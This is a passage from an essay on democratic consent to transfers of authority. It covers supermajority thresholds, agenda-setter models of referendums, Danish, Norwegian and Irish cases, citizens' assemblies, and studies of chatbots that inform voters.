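Another argument for supermajorities, unrelated to finding the right answer, is that majority voting can produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers another option to whichever one wins. If one party prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

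Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that a moderately high threshold can prevent this. They assume that policies differ along one or more dimensions, that people prefer whatever lies closest to their own ideal, and that opinion is not split into separate camps (technically, its density is concave). Under these assumptions, no option can defeat the average of everyone's ideals if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. The exact limit with *d* dimensions is 1 − (*d* / (*d* + 1))^*d*, which is 50% for one dimension, 56% for two and 58% for three, and never exceeds 63.2%.

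The theorem therefore gives a principled reason to require something near two thirds for changes that ought to last. It does not justify a three-quarters or five-sixths rule, which needs some other defence. It also fails where opinion has split into two distant camps, and people often want constitutional safeguards because of such splits.

### Whom does a veto protect?

Broad agreement is valuable even if it isn't evidence that a decision is right. A transfer that most parties support is more likely to survive a change of government, and fewer people end up on the losing side of the vote. A supermajority requirement can also stop a temporary majority from giving away powers that its successors will need. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued similarly in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a stricter rule reduces the harm a decision can do to those who oppose it but makes agreement harder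 to reach, and that a sensible threshold balances the two.

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules deny people's judgements equal weight. Section 20 lets 30 members voting no defeat 149 voting yes, so each no counts about five times as much as a yes. She also doubts that we can know in advance which existing arrangements deserve that extra weight.

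Anthony McGann argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do, even though protecting minorities is the usual argument for high thresholds. Under majority rule, today's losers can reverse a decision by drawing a few members of the winning side into a new coalition. A supermajority requirement makes that much harder, so it helps minorities that favor the status quo but not those that need a change.

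Both sides in the Danish debate claimed to defend small firms. The government said small firms couldn't afford to enforce their patents in one country after another, so they needed the new court. Christian Juhl of the Red-Green Alliance said his brother's machine shop, which had never applied for a patent, already had to watch out for 5,000 patents and would face 50,000 new ones a year. A veto would have protected the machine shop but hurt small firms with patents to enforce, and calling the rule "minority protection" doesn't settle which of them deserved protection more.

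McGann's argument is convincing for ordinary laws, but it relies on the losers being able to build a new coalition later and undo the decision. They can't do that if a transfer is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who accepts his reasoning could still want a higher threshold for lasting transfers. Denmark's transfers are legally reversible, since the constitution lets the government leave a treaty with parliament's ordinary consent. Skipper was probably exaggerating when she told parliament that Denmark could never get this power back, but once firms have organised their patents around a court, leaving it is much harder than the legal text suggests.

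The Danish rule also partly answers Schwartzberg, because the minority can only send the bill to the voters, not block it. This is presumably why the government could ignore Thulesen Dahl's offer. He could only threaten a referendum that the government might win, which made his votes less valuable. Where there is no referendum alternative, a party that holds the last few votes needed can demand much more.

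Schwartzberg would rather slow decisions down, for example through delays and repeated majority votes, than require a supermajority. Denmark does this when it amends its constitution. Parliament passes the amendment, a general election follows, the new parliament passes the same text, and then the voters decide. At least 40% of the electorate must vote yes, and only 33.6% did so for the patent court.

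Delay is more likely than a high threshold to make a decision better informed, because people can learn while they wait. When a government calls a section 20 referendum, Denmark's constitution requires the vote to be held 12 to 18 weekdays after the bill is published, which is less than the month that the Venice Commission regards as the minimum. Danes had more time in 2014, but only because the government had announced its plans months earlier.

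### How governments avoid the requirement

A stricter rule for transfers of authority applies only if somebody decides that a transfer has taken place. In Denmark, government lawyers make the first assessment. They found that joining the patent court required the section 20 procedure. They had earlier found that the Lisbon Treaty did not, so parliament approved it by an ordinary majority in 2008, and the Danish Supreme Court upheld this in 2013. Danes therefore voted on the patent court but not on the Lisbon Treaty, on which Ireland held two referendums. In 2013 the Danish government also maintained that it could join the banking union without giving up sovereignty, which would have avoided a second dispute over the five-sixths majority.

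Section 115 of Norway's constitution allows parliament to transfer powers to an international organisation by a three-quarters majority, with at least two thirds of members present. If the vote falls short, voters can't approve the transfer instead. Parliament used this procedure to join the European Economic Area in 1992, with 130 votes in favour, six more than the minimum, and 35 against.

The constitution's text contains no exception for small transfers. But over the decades governments and parliaments have treated a transfer as an ordinary treaty, which needs only a simple majority, if it is "lite inngripende", meaning that it doesn't intrude much on national powers. This is sensible up to a point, since hardly anyone would want to require three quarters of parliament to approve every technical committee with some binding power.

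In 2018 parliament used this exception to accept a package of EU energy rules that gave a role to the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators. The agency can settle disputes between national regulators about cross-border electricity. It can't give orders to Norway, which isn't an EU member, so it drafts a decision and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises Norway's side of the European Economic Area, formally adopts it. That decision binds a Norwegian regulator that is independent of the government.

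The campaign group Nei til EU (No to the EU) sued the state, arguing that the transfer needed a three-quarters majority. In October 2023 the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled that a simple majority had been enough because the transfer was not very intrusive. The court considered the kind of power involved, how far it reached, and the political and social interests it affected.

Critics can fairly say that electricity is one of the most contested subjects in Norwegian politics, and that Norway gains little control over a decision drafted by an EU agency just because the surveillance authority signs it. Defenders can answer that Norway takes part in that authority, and that the powers cover technical matters between regulators, not who owns the power stations or what households pay. The court had to judge the legal power that parliament had given away, but many of the group's supporters probably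 cared more about where that power might lead.

Parliament's bargaining over the package also suggests that governments sometimes seek wide support even when no rule requires a supermajority. To win over the Labour Party, the governing parties accepted conditions that included public ownership of future power cables to other countries. Those conditions concerned electricity, unlike what the Danish People's Party had demanded in return for its votes.

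The exception gives a government that expects to fall short of a three-quarters majority a reason to design each transfer to be just small enough to qualify. Ten modest transfers can then add up to a large one that nobody ever approved, a problem that cannot be seen in any single case. This is a form of agenda control, since whoever drafts the text influences which majority it needs. Ireland's government has avoided its own requirement more simply, by not setting a date for the patent court vote.

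Having a court decide which majority a transfer needs is better than leaving it to the government, but a ruling after the vote comes late. The Norwegian judgment came more than five years after parliament voted, when the energy rules were already in force. In 2021 parliament took a more useful approach to a package of EU railway rules by asking the Supreme Court in advance which majority it needed. The court replied that a simple majority was enough.

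## Do elites decide first and ask afterwards?

A government that must hold a referendum can still shape it. It often chooses the date and writes the text, its party leaders give much of the advice voters hear, and it decides what to do if voters say no. Where no rule requires a referendum, it also decides whether to hold one. Critics conclude from these powers that elites settle a transfer of authority first and ask voters to approve it afterwards.

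The political scientist Matt Qvortrup has supported both sides. *The Rise of Referendums* (Qvortrup, 2017) calls the referendum a "people's shield" and finds that populist leaders who push for votes generally don't get the result they want. Yet one of his books, which Democracy Community reviewed, says referendums often add to the power of an elite. Both claims can be true, because a government may hold some of these powers and lack others.

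Governments that can choose whether to hold a referendum often call one for reasons that have little to do with consent. Silagadze and Gherghina, in *Referendum Policies across Political Systems*, mention settling a dispute within a party or coalition and getting an awkward subject out of the way before an election. Such votes are also more common where voters are less free. In *Citizens at the Polls*, Altman and Altman rated countries that held national votes in 2022 and 2023 on a scale from 1 (closed autocracy) to 6 (liberal democracy). Countries where the authorities chose to call a vote averaged 2.4, while those that held mandatory votes averaged 3.8.

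### The power to write the question

Even a well-informed electorate voting freely can end up with something quite different from what it wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explained why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They studied votes in which only one body, the agenda setter, can make a proposal, and voters must choose between that proposal and the fallback that follows a no vote.

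Suppose a country can transfer any amount of authority from 0 to 10. It has transferred nothing so far, and the government wants to transfer 10. The median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other, wants 4 and votes for whichever option is closer to that. Rejecting a proposal leaves the country at 0, which is four steps below her ideal, so she will accept any proposal less than four steps above it, and anything short of 8 will pass. The government can therefore propose 7.9 and get almost twice what she wanted, even though she fully understands the proposal and nobody has misled her.

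A supermajority rule changes whose support the government needs. If the decisive voter under that rule wants only 2, she rejects anything above 4. The government then proposes 3.9, which is almost exactly what the median voter wanted. So if one side controls the text, a high threshold can serve the majority better than majority rule does. This is a better argument for supermajorities than the idea that they produce wiser decisions, but it depends on what the decisive voter wants. If she wants no transfer at all, nothing passes, and most people get less than they want.

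The fallback matters just as much. If a voter's ideal is *m* and the fallback is *q*, which is below *m*, the most she will accept is 2*m* − *q*. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 4. If a no vote would leave her as badly off as a fallback of −2, her limit rises to 10 and the government gets everything. If the fallback is 3, her limit is only 5. She would therefore be better off if the government could transfer 3 without asking anyone than if it needed her consent for the whole amount.

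Romer and Rosenthal found the same paradox in taxation, where a large majority may gain if officials can raise some tax without a vote. They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although the old bridge's condition should not affect the size of the new one.

The model assumes that everyone votes, that the proposer knows what voters want, and that the vote is held only once. It also reduces a proposal to a single quantity, which is a crude way to describe a treaty. But researchers can check its main prediction, that the proposer gets more when the fallback is worse.

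### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good testing ground because its school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a limit set by state law. The limit was based on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. The consequences of a no vote in the 1970s therefore depended largely on decisions officials had made half a century earlier. In many districts the limit was too low to keep the schools open without voters' approval, and in a few the schools did close for months.

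In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed votes on 1971–72 budgets in 111 districts. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. Officials in districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials in districts with a fallback just above it, as the model predicts.

Voters rejected the first proposal in 42 districts in the sample. Officials resubmitted the same budget in 16 of them, asked for slightly more in three, and cut the proposal by more than 2% in only ten. Voters eventually approved a budget in every district: 25 at the second attempt, 13 at the third and four at the fourth.

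Turnout usually rose in the later votes, which weakens the impression that districts simply kept asking until the answer was yes. Ladha and colleagues mention a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then approved an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children took part. A second vote can bring out people who had not realised how much they had to lose. Some Oregon districts also recorded fewer no votes when turnout was higher, which suggests that some opponents changed their minds as the schools came closer to closing, though they may still have disliked the budget.

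Voters also seemed unaware of the state grants their schools received. According to the model's estimates, they behaved as though the grants didn't exist, which raised spending by about 30%. Ladha and colleagues inferred this from the budgets, without asking voters what they knew. If the inference is right, poor information strengthened the proposer's position.

A later reform supports the finding about fallbacks. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" made officials much less able to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

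Not every proposer uses this power fully. In a study of 544 school districts in New York State, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Officials in small places may know their voters better, or have to answer to them in person. A national government negotiating a treaty has more in common with the large districts.

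### What governments do after a no

After a no vote, governments can negotiate a different deal, hold a second vote on much the same deal, or go ahead without voters' approval. Ireland's second votes on the Nice and Lisbon treaties, which followed modest concessions, fall somewhere between the first two.

Denmark probably gained the most from rejecting a treaty. In June 1992, 50.7% of voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union and prepared the way for a single currency. Seven of the eight parties in parliament then agreed on a list of demands, and in December the other EU governments accepted that Denmark would stay out of the single currency, common defence and some cooperation on justice. In May 1993, 56.7% voted for the treaty on these terms.

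The treaty's text hadn't changed, but the exemptions were real. Danish voters later refused to give up the currency exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015, then agreed to give up the defence exemption in 2022. The first no vote had split a single bundle into parts that voters could decide separately over the next 30 years. A fourth exemption, which stated that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship, was closer to repackaging, because the treaty had never been meant to replace national citizenship.

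Party advice may also have contributed to the Danish result. The Socialist People's Party recommended a no vote in 1992 and a yes vote in 1993, and the yes side needed to gain less than one percentage point to win.

In 2005, 54.7% of voters in France and 61.5% in the Netherlands rejected a treaty that would have given the EU a constitution, but they won few concessions. Governments replaced the treaty with the Lisbon Treaty, which dropped the word "constitution", the flag and the anthem but kept most of the changes to how the EU makes decisions. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had led the drafting of the constitution, wrote that the tools were the same and only their order in the toolbox had changed. Many on the French left had objected to the original treaty's emphasis on free competition. The Lisbon Treaty removed "free and undistorted competition" from the EU's list of objectives, but a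 protocol with the same legal force kept the policy.

The French and Dutch parliaments approved the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 without a referendum. Silagadze and Gherghina treat the French decision as a case of parliament overturning a binding popular vote. The government could answer that voters had rejected a different treaty, and that Nicolas Sarkozy had promised before winning the 2007 presidential election that parliament would ratify a simpler one. That promise gave the decision some legitimacy, but people choose a president for many reasons, so his victory is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about the treaty. The Dutch vote had been only advisory, and the Dutch government won national parliaments a stronger right to object to EU proposals.

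One test of whether a new text makes a concession or just repackages the old one is what a no voter can now refuse or prevent that she couldn't before. Danes could keep the krone, but French voters worried about competition policy had gained almost nothing. Reassurance is still a proper response if people rejected something the text never contained. In 2016, for instance, 61% of Dutch voters opposed an EU agreement with Ukraine, on a turnout of 32%. The government obtained a binding statement that the agreement promised Ukraine neither EU membership nor military protection, and parliament then ratified the agreement. The statement answered some objections without changing the agreement, but voters had no chance to say whether it satisfied them. Two years after the vote, parliament abolished the law that had let citizens force it.

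Greece's referendum of July 2015 fits the pattern least well because the government asked for a no and got one. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras announced the vote eight days beforehand. Voters had to decide whether to accept two technical documents from Greece's creditors, and the creditors' offer had lapsed by polling day. About 61% voted no. Eight days later, Tsipras agreed to a new loan with conditions that many Greeks considered harsher.

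The Greek referendum could not change what would happen without a deal, so it is too simple to call Tsipras's later agreement with the creditors a betrayal. The banks had closed, and without a deal Greece would probably have had to leave the euro, which polls suggested most Greeks didn't want. The creditors set the agenda and had no obligation to respect the result. Nobody had asked voters whether they would accept leaving the euro if the creditors refused to improve their offer. Greeks re-elected Tsipras in September, so many had apparently decided that he had no better option.

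### Votes that give power away

Voters sometimes approve a transfer of authority to the person asking for it. Three such votes differed greatly in how freely people could refuse and how long they had to think.

| | Liechtenstein, 2003 | Turkey, 2017 | Qatar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained | The prince | The president | The emir |
| Yes | 64.3% | 51.4% | 90.6% |
| Time for debate | About ten years of dispute | About twelve weeks after parliament approved the text | A few weeks |
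| Opponents' freedom to campaign | Free, with a rival text on the ballot | Limited by a state of emergency | Very little |
| Citizens' power to reverse it | They can force a vote, but the prince can veto most changes | None unless three fifths of parliament agree to hold a vote | None |

Qatar's vote is the easiest to judge. It ended elections to the Shura Council, the country's legislature, after only one had taken place. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* treats it as an "instant plebiscite" because so little time passed between the emir's announcement and the vote. Qatar has no political parties that could have organised opposition. Qataris also gave up one of the few means they had of objecting later. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because she would be giving up the freedom that justified letting her choose. Voting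 to end legislative elections raises much the same difficulty, even if people vote freely.

Turkish voters had a more genuine choice, and nearly half voted no. The proposal combined 18 amendments in a single question, abolishing the office of prime minister and giving the president control of the cabinet, the power to issue decrees and more influence over judicial appointments. The vote took place under emergency rule, imposed after an attempted coup in 2016. Leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party were in prison, and international observers said that the two sides had not competed on equal terms. In parliament the amendments had won 339 of 550 votes, enough to call a referendum but short of the two thirds needed to avoid one. A narrow majority of voters then approved the change, which would have failed if the referendum had required a supermajority.

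Liechtenstein comes much closer to informed consent. Prince Hans-Adam II launched his amendments as a popular initiative after years of argument with politicians over his powers. The amendments let him dismiss the government and gave him a decisive role in choosing judges. Opponents campaigned openly and only about one in six voters supported their rival text, although the prince had said he would move to Vienna if he lost.

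Unlike the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the prince could change what would happen if voters rejected his proposal. After his warning, a no vote might mean losing the monarch as well as defeating his amendments. He was entitled to leave, and voters were surely entitled to know that he might, but the warning turned a question about how much power he should have into one about whether to keep him. In 2012 citizens forced a vote on ending his veto over the results of referendums, and 76% chose to keep it. The princely family again hinted that it might withdraw from politics, so both results partly reflect how much people valued the monarchy.

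The size of a yes vote is a poor guide to whether people consented. Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe, in *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites*, counted 162 referendums in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012, where rulers held votes they were sure they would win. A few rulers lost, and the best-known case, according to Swissinfo, is Chile in 1988, when a majority voted to end Augusto Pinochet's rule.

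### How often do governments win?

If voters only ratified what elites had decided, proposals would rarely fail. They do rarely fail under authoritarian regimes, but in democracies about half do. Silagadze and Gherghina examined 620 national referendums held in Europe, excluding Switzerland, between 1793 and 2017. Proposals passed in 94.2% of votes under authoritarian regimes, 79.3% in countries moving towards democracy, and 48.0% in democracies.

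The last figure makes democratic governments look weaker than they are, because citizens had started nearly half of the democratic votes, often against the government's wishes, and many proposals failed only because too few people turned out. Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau's *World of Referendums 2024* gives the share of Swiss proposals that passed between 1970 and 2024 for each type of vote.

| Type of vote | National | Cantonal |
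|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 78.1% | 88.1% |
| Optional referendum | 70.1% | 54.2% |
| Parliament's counter-proposal | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Vote called by the authorities | – | 67.0% |
| Popular initiative | 10.4% | 26.8% |

Proposals that must go to a vote did best. The Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau suggests that the government and parliament prepare them more carefully because they know a vote will follow and a defeat would waste years of work. When a vote is possible but not certain, they may take more risks.

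Other differences could also explain the gap. An optional referendum takes place only if a law has determined opponents, while some mandatory votes are on matters that hardly anyone disputes. Labud and colleagues report that the most popular mandatory proposal in the cantons in 2025, which won 92% in Geneva, only corrected a mistake in an earlier reform.

Pass rates also don't measure how much influence voters had. In the agenda-setter model, the government wins every vote, yet the need to win cuts its proposal from 10 to just under 8. Altman and Altman make a similar point about comparing countries. Where the threat of a vote brings early compromise, as it often does with Swiss laws, citizens can have a lot of power even if few referendums take place.

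Defeats are easier to interpret, and there have been many. In October 2025, 55% of voters in Nauru rejected their government's plan to extend parliament's term from three years to four. Chile's voters rejected two proposed constitutions. In September 2022, 61.9% voted against a draft written by a mostly left-wing convention, on a turnout of 85.7%. In December 2023, almost 56% voted against a draft written by a body dominated by the right. Both drafts were closer to their drafters' ideal than to the median voter's, and both times voters could tolerate keeping the existing constitution.

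The Chilean votes also show that elites can disagree, which the charge against them overlooks. When they do, voters hear competing advice and have a good chance of stopping a proposal. Voters hear much less about a proposal's flaws when elites agree, as most of Europe's established parties did on EU treaties. In *When who and how matter*, Silagadze and Gherghina studied referendums that European authorities called between 2001 and 2013. Authorities with a comfortable majority in parliament were about five times as likely to succeed as those without one. The study covered only 31 votes, too few to tell whether these authorities persuaded more voters or parliaments agreed on proposals that people already liked.

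### Which rules give voters more influence?

A vote merely ratifies a decision if people can say yes or no but can't affect what anyone proposes or does next. Several rules make this less likely.

The most obvious remedy is to stop governments from choosing whether to hold a vote. A mandatory referendum does this, but the requirement should also cover any later agreement that replaces one the voters rejected. Under such a rule, the French government would have had to put the Lisbon Treaty to the voters. Governments would then argue that a new treaty was too different to count as a replacement, so a court would have to decide before ratification. The drawback is that a country could become a difficult partner, since other governments would know that any deal might fail twice.

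A government should also have to explain what it will do after a no vote, and make that outcome as bearable as it can. Oregon's safety net shows how much a bearable outcome reduces the proposer's power. With a treaty, the government could ask its partners to keep existing arrangements in force while it renegotiates. They may refuse, as Greece's creditors did when they let the old loan programme expire, but voters should at least know about the refusal before they vote.

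Putting a rival text on the ballot reduces the agenda setter's power. If the government proposes 7.9 and somebody else can propose 5, the median voter will choose 5. Labud and colleagues list 12 popular initiatives in the Swiss cantons in 2025 that appeared alongside a counter-proposal from parliament. The counter-proposal won more support in ten of the 12 cases. Rival texts are harder to offer when other countries have to agree, but voters could choose between negotiating aims before the talks begin.

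Uruguay gives opponents another kind of influence over the text by letting them choose which articles of a law go to a referendum. In 2022 they forced a vote on 135 of a law's 476 articles, leaving out the less controversial ones. They needed signatures from a quarter of the electorate and collected almost 800,000. The government won very narrowly. Opponents had put all 135 articles into a single question, so voters still had to accept or reject them together.

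Repeat votes are harder to regulate. A ban would have stopped Danes from accepting a better deal in 1993, and it would leave people stuck with a decision most of them had come to regret. A more sensible rule would allow a second vote only if the terms or circumstances had clearly changed, and would require the government to publish the differences. Voters should also be able to reconsider a yes. A vote ten years after a transfer would let them judge how the new authority had used its power. If leaving had become very damaging by then, the proposer would again benefit from a bad fallback, so the original agreement would need to include a workable way out.

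## Can citizens' assemblies and information tools make a vote informed?

Better rules can give voters more influence over a transfer of authority, but they don't help voters understand it. Governments mostly rely on leaflets and the campaign to inform them. Reformers have also proposed citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Another proposal is a chatbot that answers each voter's questions about the transfer.

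### From the lottery to the ballot

Ireland is the best-known example of a country using citizens' assemblies before referendums. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 combined 66 citizens with 33 politicians and an independent chair. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair followed in 2016. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) describes how same-sex marriage went from the Convention to the ballot. Abortion later took a similar route to a referendum.

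1. A market research company chose citizens at random, aiming for a fair reflection of the population by sex, age, region and class.
2. Members read briefing papers and questioned experts and campaigners. On marriage they received over a thousand submissions, and the speakers included a bishop, adults whom same-sex couples had raised, and a gay opponent of the change.
3. They discussed the question in small groups.
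4. They voted on a recommendation. In April 2013, 79% supported same-sex marriage.
5. Politicians decided what to do with it. The government published its wording on marriage in January 2015. On abortion, an all-party committee of parliament examined the Assembly's report first and also favoured a more liberal law.
6. The public voted. About 62% said yes on marriage in May 2015, and 66% on abortion in May 2018.

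The Convention's clearest influence was on politicians. Elkink and colleagues think its lopsided vote pushed Prime Minister Enda Kenny into supporting a referendum he could easily have avoided. They also think that including politicians from every party in the Convention discouraged the opposition from exploiting the issue.

Commentators at first thought the Citizens' Assembly was out of touch on abortion. Involve's *Citizens assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) cites a May 2017 poll in which 23% of the public wanted to go as far as the assembly's members did. The referendum passed a year later, but that doesn't prove the other voters had come to agree with the assembly. It asked whether to replace a constitutional ban with a power for parliament to legislate, and some people who voted yes presumably wanted a narrower law than the assembly had recommended.

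### Did Irish voters learn from their assemblies?

After the marriage vote, Elkink and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,006 adults that included four true-or-false statements about the Convention and four about what a yes vote would do. Only 56% knew that ordinary citizens had sat on the Convention, although 77% knew it had recommended the referendum.

People who knew more about the Convention were slightly more likely to have voted yes, but they knew hardly any more about the proposal. The correlation between scores on the two four-question tests was about 0.09, so one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. Elkink and colleagues welcome this weak link because it suggests that their measure captures more than a general interest in politics, but it gives little support to the hope that an assembly teaches the wider public. Such short tests are crude, and the true link may be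 somewhat stronger, but it would have to be much stronger to matter. Only 48% knew that a yes vote would not make it easier for same-sex couples to adopt, one of the main disputes in the campaign.

Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2019) studied the abortion vote in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*, using an exit poll of 3,779 voters, about a third of whom were asked three questions about the Assembly. Each correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting yes, even among people with the same views on abortion. The association was roughly half as large when they counted missing answers as wrong. They couldn't control for general political knowledge, because the pollsters had put the questions measuring it to different voters. Knowing about the Assembly may therefore just be a sign of following the news.

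Suiter and Reidy (2019) are more optimistic in *Does deliberation Help deliver informed electorates*, which compares three Irish referendums and finds that votes matched people's core values more closely when an assembly had come first. In *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, Suiter reports that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion votes, compared with 47% in an earlier referendum on children's rights. But the 47% covers only people who voted no, and turnout in that referendum was 33.5%. Marriage and abortion had also divided Irish families for years, and campaigners canvassed door to door. With so few referendums, nobody can separate the effect of an assembly from the effect of people already caring about the subject. The amendments that voters rejected in March 2024 had also begun in a citizens' assembly.

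### Oregon's one-page statement

Under a 2009 law, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together about two dozen randomly selected voters for four or five days to examine a single ballot measure. They write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. According to *Scaling up Deliberation* (Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, 2020), the statement contains the facts most panellists consider accurate and important, followed by arguments for and against the measure. It also shows how many panellists ended up on each side.

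Voters have sometimes disagreed with the panels. In 2010, 21 of 24 panellists opposed a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for some repeat offenders, but about 57% of voters approved it. Another panel supported medical marijuana shops by 13 to 11, but about 56% of voters rejected them.

John Gastil and other researchers tested the sentencing statement in an online experiment. Reading it changed what people knew, how they weighed the competing values and how they intended to vote. In a telephone survey, people who had used the statement also voted differently, though the other results were mixed. The statement could evidently change readers' minds, but the measure still passed because too few people read it or its effect on them was too small. In later surveys, only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review.

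Suiter and colleagues tried a similar page in Ireland in October 2018, just before a referendum on removing the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. They condensed the Convention's 39-page report on the subject and asked some Convention members to check the summary. They randomly assigned 776 volunteers to read the Convention's key findings, its arguments for and against, both, or neither.

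Reading the key findings improved people's answers to three of six factual questions, though this is partly reading comprehension, because the page contained some of the answers. People who read the arguments did worse on four of the six questions than people who read only the findings. Some of them had never seen the findings, but Suiter and colleagues think the opposing arguments may also have confused people. Only the group that read both felt noticeably more sympathy for people whose lives were very different from their own. Whoever designs the page faces an awkward choice, because voters ought to hear both sides but may learn fewer facts if they do.

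### Is an assembly just one more cue?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to assemblies that shape policy directly because, as Suiter and colleagues summarise her argument, they bypass public debate and so reduce democratic legitimacy. If voters simply adopt an assembly's recommendation, they defer to a few dozen strangers who discussed the question in their place.

An assembly's recommendation is probably a better cue than a party's, though. In Lupia's model, a voter should follow an endorser who shares her interests and knows something she doesn't. Citizens chosen by lot usually have no stake in a patent court, and after several days in the assembly they know more about it than she does. But they resemble voters only on average, so they may not share her particular interests. The owner of a small software firm, for example, might learn more from three dissenters who worried about software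 patents than from the 21 members who didn't.

A panel's vote count can also mislead. If a fully informed public would be evenly divided, a random panel of 24 would still split 16 to 8 or wider, in either direction, about 15% of the time. A panel of 99 would split at least two to one by chance only about once in 800 panels. A vote of 21 to 3 is unlikely to be luck, but 13 to 11 gives a voter almost no guidance. These figures assume that members judge independently, which is doubtful after several days of discussion.

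Oregon's panels therefore do well to publish their reasons as well as their votes. Gastil and Katherine Knobloch reviewed the American experiments and found that the tally alone didn't predict how readers' opinions changed, and that the statement's content mattered more. This answers much of Lafont's objection, at least for people who read the statement. There is also some evidence against blind deference from Ireland, where Elkink and colleagues found that trust in the Citizens' Assembly had no discernible effect on the abortion vote after they controlled for people's other views. If voters had just been following a trusted cue, those who trusted the Assembly more should have been more likely to vote as it recommended.

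The organisers' choice of experts is harder to defend. Most of those with detailed knowledge of a proposed patent court are patent lawyers, officials and firms that own patents, and many of them would gain from the court. Even an honest organiser could easily choose witnesses who all support it. Letting the main campaigners on each side choose some witnesses and check the briefing papers would help, but somebody must still decide who the main campaigners are.

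Assembly members also have to defend their opinions to people who disagree, which voters who only read the assembly's findings in the post don't have to do. Colombo concludes from a laboratory experiment in Scotland during the 2014 independence campaign that people tend to favour arguments that fit what they already believe, but do so less when they have to justify their position to others. In her view, voters need both balanced information and a reason to treat it fairly.

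### Chatbots that explain the ballot

Voters can at least ask a chatbot follow-up questions, and some already use one to inform their vote. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot on three of California's November 2024 ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes. The chatbot took its information from the state's 144-page official voter guide. About four weeks before the election, they randomly gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide. Each voter answered five questions about one measure and received a small payment for each correct answer.

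| | Official guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered wrongly | 24.3% | 10.6% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time spent on a question of their own | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Chose to look at another measure | 7% | 12% |
| Correct answers a week later, without the aid | 66% | 66% |

The chatbot cut errors by more than half on questions whose answers were deep in the guide. People using it were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. This may matter more, since an overconfident voter has no reason to check. The chatbot made no difference on basic questions. It gave no answer to about 11% of queries, often because the guide didn't contain one.

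The test measured how well people could look things up more than how well they understood them. About 35% of the queries were pasted quiz questions. This may explain why the advantage had disappeared a week later. Forgetting matters less if people can consult the chatbot while they fill in a postal ballot, but only about 13% of participants used their guide or chatbot again during that week.

Participants who went back to the chatbot remembered more facts, while those who went back to the guide gave better reasons for how they planned to vote. Participants chose whether to return, so these results may only reflect differences between the people. Still, consent depends more on having reasons than on remembering facts, so it would be worrying if chatbots helped only with remembering facts.

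Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but their results don't rule out a large one. Chatbot users were nine percentage points more likely to say they had supported the crime measure, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

People who would otherwise search the internet may learn little more from a chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which using a chatbot and searching the internet improved political knowledge by about the same amount.

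The accuracy of AI voting tools depends heavily on their sources. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) warns that general chatbots may give Americans voting rules from the wrong year or state. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. Researchers tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Users rated it accurate and unbiased, but people who need a guide will have trouble noticing its mistakes.

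The same problem affects a German chatbot modelled on voting advice websites, which compare a person's opinions with the parties' positions. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 331 people before the 2024 European election. Users could ask the chatbot anything, then respond to ten policy statements to get a ranking of parties. Participants spent about ten minutes with it, and 39% finished the statements. Less educated people were more likely to feel informed, which is encouraging because conventional voting advice sites mostly attract educated users. But the chatbot relied on its general training rather than party documents, so some people may have felt informed by wrong answers.

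*CivicChats*, which describes a set of chatbots for ballot measures, separates whether the chatbots converse well from whether they improve voters' decisions. Its developers have begun a study of voters to test the second. Newer models will probably make fewer factual errors than the small 2024 model in *BallotBot*. They may help less with voters forgetting what they learned, or with people who never open the chatbot.

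### Does a chatbot influence people as a discussion would?

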